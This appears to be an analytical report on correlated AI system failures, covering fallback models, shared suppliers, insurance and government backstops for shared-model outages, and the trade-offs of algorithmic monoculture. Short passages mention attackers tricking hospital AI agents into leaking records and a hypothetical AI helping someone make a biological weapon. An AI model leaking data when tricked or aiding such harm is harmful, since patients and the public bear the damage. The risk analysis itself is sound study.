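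Jo and colleagues also proved that a baseline with enough hidden factors can account for any pattern of agreement, so researchers have to decide which kinds of agreement to regard as ordinary and justify that choice. They leave open whether the models in Helm share faults, but conclude that some of those in Hugging Face do, because the Hugging Face models fell into two clusters that corresponded more closely to who had built them than to which subjects they were good at.

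Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, reports a similar drop in a larger study, which comes from a small independent publisher and lists an AI system as co-author. Across 27,842 questions, the median CAPA between models was 0.498, but the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. When ten models answered 1,500 new questions, a small positive link remained between models from different families. Unlike Jo and colleagues, Zinner found that models that failed together were hardly more likely to come from the same developer. It is therefore uncertain how much a buyer gains simply by choosing a second company.

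A hospital that wants to know whether its fallback will help should use the unadjusted figure. If both models miss a tumor because the scan is blurred, the fallback has still failed, however hard the case was. The adjusted figure helps the hospital decide how to respond. If the scan doesn't show the tumor, no other model can find it there, so the hospital needs a better scanner or another test. If both models miss the tumor because their training data had too few examples, a model trained on different data might catch it.

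### Common errors and rare disasters

Fallbacks matter most in rare, serious failures, but test scores describe frequent, mostly harmless errors. Two models can therefore have a low error correlation on a test even if they always fail together in the serious cases. Suppose that two models each misread 20% of ordinary scans, independently, and that one scan in a thousand shows a rare cancer that both always miss. The correlation between their errors over all scans, ρ, is only 0.004, so the models look independent. But if the other errors are minor and a doctor soon corrects them, the second model gives no protection against the error most likely to kill a patient.

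Conversely, two models may share hundreds of trivial errors, such as the same outdated fact, yet a malicious document that fools one may not fool the other. Test answers also can't predict a power cut or a government ban.

Stress tests reveal more about rare mistakes than ordinary questions do, but their results depend on the type of stress. Zinner found that severely conflicting instructions raised the rate of joint failure to 4.3 times its normal level. When several current models received the same false evidence, the results were too imprecise to show whether the models failed together more often than usual. Neither experiment shows how often such conditions arise in practice.

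Estimating ρ from real failures takes too long. If two systems are each down 2% of the time, a ρ of 0.3 implies about 2.3 days a year when both are down. If each day is independent of the next, there is still about a 10% chance of a year with no such day. A hospital that went a year without losing both systems at once therefore could not confidently rule out a ρ of 0.3. Its own records would be almost useless for failures that happen once a decade.

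### One supplier behind several services

It is often easier to study what causes outages than to measure their correlation, ρ, directly. If two services are each down 2% of the time and shared equipment causes 30% of that downtime, ρ is about 0.3. A customer who knows which suppliers two services share, and how often those suppliers fail, can therefore roughly estimate ρ without waiting for both services to go down.

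On November 18, 2025, a failure at the internet company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT, OpenAI's video app Sora and, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025), Claude. About 20% of the world's websites depend on Cloudflare, which helps their pages load faster. The outage lasted about five and a half hours. If two AI services were each down 2% of the time and failed independently, both would be down at once for only about three and a half hours a year. One shared failure of this length each year would more than double that.

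The models had not failed, so a company running a model on its own machines, or with another route to the same hosted model, could have kept working. But few customers would think to ask which company delivers their AI supplier's web pages.

The September 2026 outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok have no confirmed common cause and are harder to interpret. Grok went down at 6:30 a.m. Pacific time and stayed down for three and a half hours, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Xinhua reported that the status page listed trouble with the connections that business software uses in both the eastern and western United States, so a customer using both of Grok's regions could have lost both. Claude recovered by 9:16. OpenAI dated its routing error to 7:43 and later recorded a second period of errors. Users also reported problems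 with Gemini, according to Walker, though Google had not confirmed an outage.

Even if the Memphis failure affected Anthropic, which rents computing power from SpaceX there, it might not have stopped Claude everywhere. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* reports that Anthropic also uses infrastructure from Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

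ITPro reports that some users of the social network X think people who had lost Grok and Claude rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, since ChatGPT's problems began more than an hour after Grok's, but the theory is speculation, and OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention a surge of users. If the theory were right, two services with no shared equipment would still have a positive ρ, because the failure of one would cause the failure of the other. Spare capacity would then lower ρ, but a separate data center would not.

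AI agents that choose their own fallbacks could make such rushes worse. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models to name something, such as a city, and rewarded them for choosing differently from another player. Two copies of the same model gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people. Pairs of different models matched less often than copies but more often than people. The models often wrote, correctly, that they should pick something obscure, but then picked the same obscure thing. They did better when they first had to list many answers and choose one at random. Picking a city is much simpler than rerouting a hospital's work, but the result suggests that a thousand agents with the same instructions might not spread evenly across the services that still work.

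Shared suppliers also matter to insurers, who would face claims from many customers at once.

### Safer alone, exposed together

So far, each calculation has followed one hospital. A regulator also has to consider the hospitals together, because a choice that makes each one safer can make it more likely that they all fail at once. Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) described this conflict among banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*. A bank that spreads its money over several kinds of asset is less likely to fail. But if all banks spread their money in the same way, a loss large enough to ruin one will ruin them all. A regulator who especially fears many failures at once may therefore want banks to differ from each other, even if each bank then takes more risk.

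Suppose there are two hospitals and two AI models, A and B, that fail independently. Each month, each model has a 1.5% chance of a minor failure and a 0.5% chance of a severe one. A minor failure stops the model's work, but a hospital can stay open with half its work stopped. A severe failure corrupts the hospital's patient records, so the hospital has to close even if it used the model for only half its work.

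If one hospital uses only A and the other only B, each has a 2% chance of closing. Both close only if both models fail, which has a probability of 0.04%.

Now suppose that each hospital gives half its work to each model. A minor failure of one model alone no longer closes a hospital, and each hospital's chance of closing falls to 1.02%. But both hospitals now close if either model fails severely or if both have minor failures in the same month. Because the hospitals always close together, the chance of losing both is also 1.02%, about 25 times as high as before.

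With these numbers, specializing is better for society only if losing both hospitals at once does more than four times the damage of losing one. If there is another hospital an hour away, sharing the same mix may be better.

The dilemma is much less severe if hospitals can keep one model in reserve instead of using both every day. A hospital that switches from A to B only when A has a minor failure is not exposed to B's severe failures the rest of the time. The table assumes that switching is instant and each model has enough spare capacity.

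| Arrangement | Chance that a given hospital closes | Chance that both close |
|---|---|---|
| One uses A, the other B, with no reserve | 2% | 0.04% |
| Both split their work between A and B | 1.02% | 1.02% |
| Both use A and keep B in reserve | 0.53% | 0.53% |
| One uses A with B in reserve, the other B with A in reserve | 0.53% | 0.04% |

The last arrangement is best for each hospital and for the public. But a hospital that cares only about its own closures has no reason to bring it about, because its risk is 0.53% whether its neighbor chooses the same main model or the other one. If A is even slightly better than B, both hospitals will use A and keep B in reserve, so they will always close at the same time.

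## Can private insurance make up the difference?

Insurers could help with the shortage of fallbacks by paying for the damage when an AI system fails, or by charging less to hospitals that keep an independent fallback. Both are harder when a single failure affects most of an insurer's customers at once.

### Why pooling needs separate losses

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 hospitals a policy that pays $1 million if their AI system fails for a long time, and each hospital has a 1% chance of such a failure each year. If the failures are independent, the insurer pays about 10 claims a year, or $10,000 per policy. It would face more than 20 claims in a year less than once every 600 years, so a reserve of $20 million is nearly always enough. If keeping money in reserve costs 8% a year, that adds $1,600 to each policy, and the premium comes to about $11,600 before administrative costs.

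Now suppose all the hospitals use the same model, which fails for everyone or for no one. The average is still 10 claims a year, but the insurer gets none in 99 years out of 100 and 1,000 in the other. It now needs a reserve of $1 billion, which adds $80,000 to the annual price of each policy. Each hospital would have to pay about $90,000 a year for a policy that pays out $10,000 a year on average. An insurer that charged only $11,600 would go bankrupt when the model failed.

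Selling more policies doesn't solve the problem, even when losses are only weakly correlated. If any two hospitals' claims have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for the effective number of systems implies that 1,000 policies spread the risk only about as well as 10 independent ones, and that a million policies would hardly do better.

Insurers cover some disasters that strike thousands of customers at once, such as hurricanes. A reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) can use one reserve for Florida's hurricanes and Japan's earthquakes because the worst of both are unlikely to come in the same year. It could use that reserve for AI failures too if it knew how bad the worst one might be. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that nobody knows this. Hurricane losses rise with the physical strength of the storm, which insurers can measure, but there is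 no obvious scale for how severe a model's fault is, and the number of businesses that depend on the model keeps growing. Selling to different industries doesn't reduce the risk much either. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) points out that companies use the same few models for hiring, lending, health care and legal research.

### Concentration and correlation

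Customers can also fail together without sharing a supplier. On November 23, 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published *The AI resilience challenge*, which distinguishes two ways losses can spread. According to Cueto (2026), in *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together*, "concentration" means that many organizations rely on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. "Correlation" means that apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision rules. Zurich's "correlation" is narrower than ρ, which includes joint failures from any cause.

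An insurer can look for concentration by asking customers who their suppliers are and who supplies those suppliers. Correlation is harder to find in advance. It may show up only after the insurer has sold the policies, as a pattern of claims, complaints or lawsuits against unrelated companies. If two models miss the same rare tumor, for example, the hospitals that use them might face lawsuits over several years. That would give an insurer some time to raise its prices, which it would not have if a data center failed.

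The study is based on 50 interviews from July to September 2026, 36 with Zurich executives and 14 with outside specialists. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) notes that the study identifies possible vulnerabilities but doesn't measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. The study is therefore better evidence of what insurers worry about than of how much they could lose.

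The researchers sorted AI risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread. Existing insurance can in principle cover the first zone, which contains limited losses with understandable causes. In the fourth zone, nobody can predict much about the causes or scale of losses. Zurich adds that a risk can move between zones as companies get better at recovering from failures. A tested fallback could therefore make a company easier to insure.

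### What money can't replace

Insurance pays out after a loss, but it doesn't keep the work going as a fallback does. When only one hospital's AI system fails, insurance can be nearly as good as a fallback, because the hospital can use the payout to have others do the work. Suppose ten hospitals each read 100 scans a day and can each manage 10 more. If one loses its AI system and can't read any scans, the other nine can read 90 of the missing 100, and the insurer can pay them for it. If nine hospitals lose their systems, the tenth can read only 10 of the missing 900. Offering it more money would change whose scans it reads first, but not how many it reads.

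Insurance can pay for overtime to catch up on work that can wait until the system is back. It can also keep hospitals and their suppliers from going bankrupt after a long failure, which would reduce the systemic loss. But it can't help a patient who needed a scan read that morning. Society as a whole can't buy a service that nobody can perform, unless it can get help from somewhere the failure did not reach.

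### What insurers cover today

Leung and colleagues compared 55 types of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using public material available up to May 2026. They sorted the threats into four tiers.

| Tier | Insurers' position | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some openly offer cover | A model states something false as fact |
| 2 | Older policies don't make clear whether they apply | An AI component of unknown origin causes damage |
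| 3 | Some ordinary policies exclude the risk | AI-generated building plans contain errors |
| 4 | Conventional private insurance doesn't fit | A model that many customers share fails |

The fourth tier also includes AI agents with a dangerous combination of permissions and companies that lie about their AI. Companies should fix the first problem by redesigning the agents, and insurers have long refused to cover deliberate deception. The researchers consider the failure of a shared model the only new problem of the three. Such a failure could come from a security flaw or from a government order like the one that took Fable 5 off the market. It does not meet three of the researchers' six conditions for an insurable risk: losses are not independent, the largest possible loss has no clear limit, and insurers couldn't charge a price that customers would pay. The price is too high because losses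 are not independent, as the $90,000 premium in the hospital example shows.

One condition is that customers cannot make losses worse by being careless. Leung and colleagues consider this largely met because customers have no control over whether their supplier fails. But customers decide whether to keep a fallback, which affects how much they lose when the supplier fails.

Estimates of how much insurers cover depend on which policies one counts. In Leung and colleagues' study, insurers had a public position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations of threat and product, and just over half of those positions were offers of cover. The researchers call this an upper limit because they included many specialist AI products and accepted advertised claims as true. Allen reproduces an analysis of 14 AI risks under eight standard kinds of corporate policy, adapted from work by the insurance broker Aon. Cover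 was available for 13 of the 112 combinations, limited for 9 and excluded for the other 90.

Insurers are also adding exclusions. According to Allen, more than 60 US insurers asked state regulators in 2026 for permission to exclude AI from future policies, and regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. W. R. Berkley proposed to reject any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers that get permission might not use the exclusions, and AIG has said it has no current plans to. Cueto cites an August Reuters report that QBE, MSIG and Beazley were mostly clarifying how their existing cyber policies apply to AI.

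Specialist AI policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. A customer can't expect much from the developer either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. A hospital that pays OpenAI $200,000 a year and loses $5 million in an outage could recover no more than $200,000 from the company.

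Many of these exclusions concern lawsuits over harm that AI does to other people. A hospital that loses its AI system instead needs a policy that covers its own losses when a supplier fails. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM list an outage at a critical AI provider among four situations that involve different policies, but they do not specify which policy would pay. In a guide for risk managers, the insurer Chubb tells buyers to check whether their policy treats a vendor's failure as "outsourced provider risk".

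Allen reports that in May 2026 the insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey called concerns about AI's insurability "either exaggerated or unwarranted." Existing policies already pay some AI claims, and the two scholars expect specialist insurance to develop as it did for cyberattacks. Allen replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and that a single fault in an AI model could affect many more companies at once than a typical data breach. Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about separate losses, such as those from one chatbot's bad advice, but the history of cyber insurance is less reassuring about a failure that affects every customer of a leading model.

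### Could premiums reward a fallback?

In principle, an insurer could correct part of the externality. Suppose one of the 1,000 hospitals that use model A moves to model B, which is just as reliable and fails independently. If A fails, the insurer would pay 999 claims instead of 1,000, so it can reduce its reserve by $1 million. That saves it $80,000 a year, and it could offer the hospital a discount of almost that much. If half the hospitals moved, a reserve of $500 million would cover the failure of either model, and the average premium would fall from $90,000 to about $50,000. The discount would work much like the tax on common crops that Weitzman proposed, but it would not require a government.

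A hospital that kept B as a tested fallback could earn a similar discount without giving up A. The insurer would reduce its reserve by the amount it could rely on the fallback to save.

These discounts would reflect only what the insurer has to pay. They would leave out harm to patients who go without scans, unless those patients sue the hospital and its policy covers the claim. The incentive also weakens if A's users are spread over many insurers, since each insurer then covers only a small part of the common risk. A reinsurer that covers all those insurers would still face the whole loss, but it could charge them for it only if they reported which models their customers use.

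To set a fair discount, an insurer would need to know several things about each customer:

- Which models does it use, and which companies and data centers do they depend on?
- Has the fallback ever done the customer's real work, and how long did the switch take?
- Has the fallback's supplier reserved capacity that the customer can use even if everyone else wants it too?
- How likely is the fallback to fail together with the main system, which is hard to measure even for researchers?

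A test could answer the second question fairly cheaply. Leung and colleagues suggest that insurance contracts could use such tests, but say the approach works only if the second supplier's capacity is "real rather than nominal". Zurich also advises companies to test whether they can switch to alternatives. But in a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 participants, which Allen quotes, insurers often could not tell whether a customer used AI in its ordinary business at all.

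Insurers have improved safety in other fields. Allen cites fire insurers, who require buildings to follow safety codes, and car insurers, who fund crash tests. The legal research organization LawAI explains that once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps the savings from any further drop in risk. The record in computer security is disputed. An OECD.AI article, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, credits insurers' questionnaires and discounts with improving security at many businesses. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose study Allen summarizes, found that cyber insurers mostly competed on price, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. Insurers could easily check fallbacks just as poorly, letting a customer tick a box for a second supplier it has never used.

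### How cover can weaken the incentive

Insurance can also make customers less careful, which economists call *moral hazard*. Suppose a fallback costs a hospital $5,000 a year and would prevent 80% of a $1 million loss that has a 1% chance of happening each year. The fallback saves an uninsured hospital $8,000 a year on average, so it is worth buying. It saves a fully insured hospital nothing if the premium is the same with or without it. If the hospital had to bear a fifth of any loss, the fallback would still save it only $1,600 a year. The hospital will keep the fallback only if the insurer requires it or lowers the premium by enough to cover the rest of the cost.

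*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm overall only when insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh any increase in harm that insurance causes. Trout's main case is the catastrophes AI developers might cause. He thinks insurers could do a lot of good there, but probably only if the government required developers to buy carefully designed cover. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although it did not fund the research.

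Companies may also become careless because they wrongly believe they are insured. In a survey by the Geneva Association (2025), a think tank for the insurance industry, more than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed that their policies covered risks from generative AI. Since many ordinary policies exclude those risks, some of these firms may have neither insurance nor a fallback.

An expected bailout can be worse than insurance, because companies pay no premium for it and nobody checks their precautions. Trout calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard". Bailouts could also encourage monoculture by giving companies another reason to choose the most common model. Suppose the government will compensate hospitals only if hundreds fail at once, and nearly all hospitals use model A. A hospital that uses A can expect the government to pay for its $1 million loss if A fails. Model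 B is equally reliable, but if it fails, a hospital that uses it will probably fail alone and bear the loss itself, which costs it about $10,000 a year on average.

### What a public backstop can add

Governments have stepped in before when a risk was too large for private insurers. Allen compares three schemes that might serve as models for AI.

| Scheme | Obstacle it removed | Why AI is harder |
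|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, US, 1957 | Private insurers would not cover nuclear accidents at a price power companies could pay, because the largest losses were too big for them. | The US has about a hundred reactors, at known sites and under one regulator. Companies have built AI into millions of business processes. |
| Pool Re, UK, 1993 | Reinsurers had stopped covering terrorism in commercial property after two large bombings in London, so insurers had nobody to share the risk with. | It is hard to say which companies and losses belong in a pool for AI. |
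| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, US, 2002 | Private insurers could not hold enough money for another attack on the scale of September 11. | Officials would have to decide whether thousands of scattered losses came from one model failure. |

A government has an advantage over a private insurer because it can borrow after a disaster instead of keeping the money ready beforehand. If it agreed to pay everything above $20 million for the 1,000 hospitals, the insurer would no longer need its $1 billion reserve, and most of the extra $80,000 per policy would disappear. After a disaster, the government would pay $980 million, which it could recover over time. A 2025 memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a US think tank, proposes such a program for cyberattacks, modeled on the terrorism program that expires in 2027. It argues that recovering the money this way could bring the cost to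 taxpayers close to zero (FDD 2025).

Recovering the money from the 1,000 hospitals over ten years would cost each of them $98,000 a year, more than the premium they had avoided. Spreading it over 100,000 insurance customers would cost each of them $980 a year, but then companies that kept good fallbacks would pay for those that did not.

Leung and colleagues also considered private ways to share the loss. Hospitals could form a mutual pool, in which members insure each other. Such a pool is easiest to run if its members use AI in similar ways, but similar members are likely to fail together, so the pool would still need outside cover for the worst losses. Insurers could instead sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers lose their money if a specified disaster happens. That would bring in investors with much more capital, but there is no agreed definition of the disaster. If the bond depended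 on the length of an outage, for instance, a long outage might trigger it after doing little damage, while a shorter one could do great damage without triggering it. Leung and colleagues expect a government backstop to come last, since no shared AI failure has yet been bad enough to create political pressure for one.

Allen wants the US government to cover catastrophic AI losses after insurers have paid a large initial amount. He argues that if the optimists are right, this backstop would cost nothing because it would never have to pay. That argument leaves out moral hazard, since a backstop can lead companies to drop their fallbacks long before it pays a claim.

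The terrorism schemes are a poor guide to this danger because the owner of an office building can do little to prevent an attack, so insurance hardly changes how likely one is. A hospital, by contrast, decides whether to keep a fallback, and its decision determines much of the loss. Nuclear power is a closer comparison because the operator's precautions matter a great deal, but a regulator monitors the plants. A backstop for AI would need a similar check, such as paying in full only those customers who had recently run their real work on an independent system.

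## When does having more AI systems make things worse?

If insurers or governments rewarded customers for keeping an independent fallback, more AI systems would be in use. A total loss of service would become less likely, but each extra system could also do harm that the others can't prevent.

### When one failure is enough

Suppose that over the next ten years, each AI system has a 2% chance of going out of service for good and a separate 2% chance of causing irreversible harm to the public, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. If n systems fail independently, the probability that all of them go out of service is 0.02ⁿ, and the probability that at least one causes such harm is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

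| Independent systems | Chance that all go out of service | Chance that at least one causes the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.04% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 5.9% |
| 5 | 0.00000032% | 9.6% |

The argument for fallback diversity is about the middle column, where the second system brings nearly all the benefit. The last column keeps rising by almost two percentage points with each added system.

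Independence between systems makes a fallback more useful, but it also raises the risk of harm that one system can cause alone. Suppose each of two systems has a 2% chance of causing such harm. The chance that at least one does is the sum of their individual chances minus the chance that both do, so a positive correlation lowers it. It is 4.0% if the systems are independent and 3.4% if the correlation is 0.3. Five systems with exactly the same flaws would be no more likely to cause the harm than one.

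Engineers know from other machines that adding a component can make one kind of failure less likely and another more likely. Two valves on parallel pipes are more likely than one to let water through when it is needed, but also more likely to leak when both should be shut. *Optimization of Series-Parallel-Series Networks* extends the usual calculation of how many spare components to install so that it covers components, like these valves, that can fail in more than one way.

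The same formula applies to people's decisions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of well-meaning people who can each take some action alone. Each person estimates the action's value with a random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful by an amount equal to the standard deviation of the errors, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly judging it good. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%. AI developers who each decide whether a powerful model is safe to release are in a similar position, even without commercial pressure. The reverse problem arises when anyone can block an action. If a hospital gives a treatment only when all its models approve, each extra model makes a wrong refusal more likely.

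The risk rises from 2% to 9.6% if a flawed system is certain to cause the harm however few people use it. Suppose a flawed system has a 50% chance of causing the harm if everyone uses it, and a correspondingly smaller chance if fewer people do. The total risk is then 1% with one system, and only about 1.3% with five systems that each have a fifth of the users. The number of systems therefore matters most when a single misuse is enough to cause the harm. An idle reserve model adds little risk as long as nobody can steal it.

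### The case for a single algorithm

Hedden and Raghavan examined three kinds of objection to monoculture, mainly in hiring.

The most common objection is that a shared algorithm will reject the same people everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people left without one. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, using random rankings. A shared ranking has six possible orders, and candidate C ends up without a job in two of them. Two separate rankings have 36 possible combinations, and C ends up without a job in 12, so the chance is one third either way.

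A shared algorithm can be more or less likely than several different ones to exclude a whole social group, depending on how biased the algorithms are. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, using only one guarantees that a group will be excluded, while using several might not. If no algorithm is that biased, a single one can't exclude a whole group, but several together could still do so by accident. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect when every decision comes from one algorithm.

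Another objection to a shared algorithm is that it may reduce applicants' control over their own prospects, because someone rejected by one firm may have no way to do better at the next. But a good algorithm would take new qualifications into account. A shared algorithm might also encourage people to learn how to score well without becoming better at the job. Hedden and Raghavan answer that applicants can also target one algorithm out of many, and that averaging many algorithms' scores makes doing so less rewarding.

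They take the objection about information more seriously. In their simulations, firms chose among 1,000 candidates, and each estimate of a candidate's ability had a random error half as large as the typical spread in ability. Firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that all relied on one estimate. But firms did best when they all used an *ensemble*, here the average of the independent estimates. Averaging five estimates cuts the typical error from 0.5 to 0.22. But the simulations assume that the errors are independent. If the errors had a correlation of 0.6, averaging would cut the typical error only to 0.41.

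Hedden and Raghavan think perhaps the most compelling objection to a monoculture is that it explores too little. Suppose doctors can choose between two treatments, and the better one happens to do badly in its first few patients. If all doctors see the same records and choose whatever looks best so far, they may abandon the better treatment for good. Several groups with separate records are less likely to all make that mistake. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, separate groups together identify the better option more often than one group with shared records.

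An ensemble did well even in Hedden and Raghavan's simulated hiring market. Firms that pooled their initial information hired much better people than firms with separate algorithms, and society learned roughly as much about who the best candidates were. Hedden and Raghavan concede that an ensemble may be impractical, because somebody has to pay for the separate algorithms or data it combines.

### Does the case carry over to fallbacks?

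The reply about exclusion depends on firms competing for the same people, but hospitals don't compete for patients' scans. If a shared model misses a patient's tumor, no other patient gets a diagnosis instead, and a second opinion from another hospital will repeat the mistake. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that medicine is structured differently and leave it to future work.

A hospital could average the readings of three models, forming an ensemble, and make fewer errors than with any one of them. Whether this also protects it from an outage depends on who runs the models. If three suppliers run them separately and the hospital can work with any two, it can continue when one supplier fails. If one company runs all three in the same data center, a single power cut stops them all. In both cases, somebody has to keep developing the separate models, so the ensemble relies on diversity among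 AI systems rather than replacing it.

The exploration argument favors active diversity over a standby reserve. If five hospitals use one model and five use another, doctors can compare how the two perform on real patients. A reserve model that reads only occasional test scans provides much less evidence.

### How much can free choice cost?

Hedden and Raghavan also rely on a result by Kleinberg and colleagues, who extended Kleinberg and Raghavan's model of firms that hire in turn. In the extended model, each firm can choose from any number of sources of advice, some shared and some private. The firms are in equilibrium when none of them can gain by being the only one to change its source. The *price of anarchy* is the highest total value the firms could achieve, divided by the total in the worst equilibrium.

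Kleinberg and colleagues proved that this ratio is at most 2. The idea of the proof is to look at the people whom the firms would hire under the best arrangement, and ask what happens to them at equilibrium:

1. Earlier firms may already have hired people who account for at least half of the best total. The equilibrium total is then at least half of the best.
2. Otherwise, more than half of the value is still available when each firm's turn comes. A firm could get its part by switching to the advice it would use under the best arrangement. Since no firm wants to switch, the firms must already be doing at least that well.

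The loss can come close to this limit. Suppose 100 firms choose from a huge pool in which one candidate is worth 1, another is worth almost 1, and the rest are worth nothing. Firms can use one of two sources to rank the candidates. The first always ranks the best candidate first but puts the others in random order. The second always puts both valuable candidates somewhere in the top 100. If all firms use the first source, they will almost certainly miss the other valuable candidate, whereas they would hire both if they all used the second. Yet no firm gains by switching alone, because its chance of getting a valuable candidate is about one in 100 either way.

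The bound of 2 holds only if every source is at least as likely to rank any two candidates correctly as to reverse them. If the correct order can be as little as 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the bound rises to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², or about 2.6 for δ = 0.2. With no limit on how inaccurate the sources can be, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

The hiring model leaves out outages and systemic losses, the losses that matter most for fallbacks, because it assumes that a hire is never worth less than zero and that the total is the sum of what each firm gains. In the earlier example of 100 institutions, model A was worth 100 a year to each institution, model B was worth 97, and each model had a 2% chance of failing. Suppose that n failures at once cost society 40n² instead of n². If everyone uses A, the total value is 10,000 minus an expected loss of 8,000, which leaves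 2,000. If half use B, about 5,770 is left, nearly three times as much. But if each institution bears a hundredth of the total loss, none has a reason to switch to B first, because it would give up 3 in value and reduce its share of the expected loss by only about 1.6.

### What one well-tested model gains

A model that everyone uses can be safer than any of several less popular ones. Suppose each new model has 32 serious flaws, and each team of testers finds and fixes half of those that remain. Five teams working on the same model leave one flaw, but if each team works on a different model, each model still has 16.

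Wide use also reveals rare flaws sooner. If a model reads 100,000 scans a day, a flaw that affects one scan in a million will show up after about ten days on average. If five models split those scans equally, each model's flaws take about 50 days to appear. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed using this advantage deliberately, by having many copies of the same program share the work of watching for flaws and attacks and warn each other when they detect one.

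The US Air Force faced this choice when it planned to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008) reports the conclusions of an expert workshop, which Schneider wrote up with the computer scientist Ken Birman. The experts concluded that the effect of uniform software depends on what an attacker exploits.

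| What the attacker exploits | Effect of uniform software |
|---|---|
| Mistakes in how someone set up a machine | Safer, because experts can prepare one configuration carefully |
| Flaws in the software itself | More dangerous, because one attack works everywhere |
| Trust between machines on a network | Safer, because the attacker has fewer different ways in |

The workshop advised the Air Force to go ahead because experts believed that set-up mistakes were the main weakness, although they had no data to confirm this. It also expected attackers to turn to software flaws once the easy targets were gone. It recommended automatically varying the internal layout of each copy of a program, so that an attack would often crash the program instead of taking control of it. This protects patients' records better than it protects the service, because a crash still interrupts the service.

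Schneier, whose 2010 essay raised doubts about the farming analogy, also argued that a network is roughly as secure as its weakest part, and that one operating system run by experts is far safer than two set up by less expert staff. Using more AI systems can similarly give attackers more ways in. Suppose a hospital runs AI agents on models A and B, and both can read every patient's records. If an attacker has a 10% chance of tricking A and an independent 16% chance of tricking B, the chance of a leak is 24.4%, compared with 10% if the hospital used only A.

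The workshop proposed giving each machine only the access it needs. If each agent could read only a different half of the records, the hospital would lose 13% of them on average, instead of having a 24.4% chance of losing them all. The average loss would still be higher than with A alone, but losing every record would require two successful attacks. A standby model needs no access until the hospital switches to it.

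### Flaws that nobody has found

More testing doesn't help against a flaw that all the testers miss. In the example with 32 flaws, the common model ends up with only one, but every hospital has it. Hospitals with different models have more failures overall but are less likely to fail at the same time.

Tests and safeguards can also share a weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that always fail together, and so protect no better than one. The paper therefore says researchers should often choose a technique with unusual weaknesses over one that fails less often but at the same time as the others.

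Uniformity can look harmless until conditions change. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026), which studies AI-assisted software development, found that scores fell further between the public and final private leaderboards in competitions where entries were more alike. Shared blind spots could explain this, but harder competitions could also produce both similar entries and larger drops.

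*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* shows that agreement among AI agents can help or hurt a market. In its simulated stock market, some traders were AI agents and others acted at random. When the agents had accurate information about a share's value, replacing more random traders with agents kept the price closer to that value. The researchers then showed every agent comments claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. Under this condition, a larger share of agents made prices less accurate, and a market of agents alone had five to seven times the baseline error. Each market contained only one family of models, so the result is better evidence about adding copies than about mixing different models.

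Whether separate models would catch a hidden flaw depends on its cause. *Monoculture Robust Learning* distinguishes errors caused by random choices during training from errors caused by gaps in the data. Retraining on the same data can correct the first kind but usually not the second. Suppose a rare cancer appears in one scan in a thousand, and a model can recognize it only if its training data include an example. A set of 1,000 scans has a 37% chance of containing none, so five models trained on the same set have a 37% chance of all missing the cancer. If each trains on its own set, the chance falls to 0.7%.

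However, one model trained on all 5,000 scans also has a 0.7% chance of missing the cancer. It is better for patients than five separate models, because every hospital can detect the cancer in the other 99.3% of cases, whereas each separate model would still miss it 37% of the time. If hospitals can share their scans, pooling them is therefore the better protection against gaps in the data, but it doesn't protect against a software fault or a government order.

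### When a backup makes people careless

An extra system can also change how people behave. After the September 11 attacks, the political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards at nuclear plants could make the plants less secure. One of the new guards might help the attackers, guards might leave the work to each other, and managers who felt safer might take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested these three ideas in a simulation in *How a System Backfires* and found support for two. A hospital with a backup system might similarly neglect its main one, or let more radiologists go than it otherwise would.

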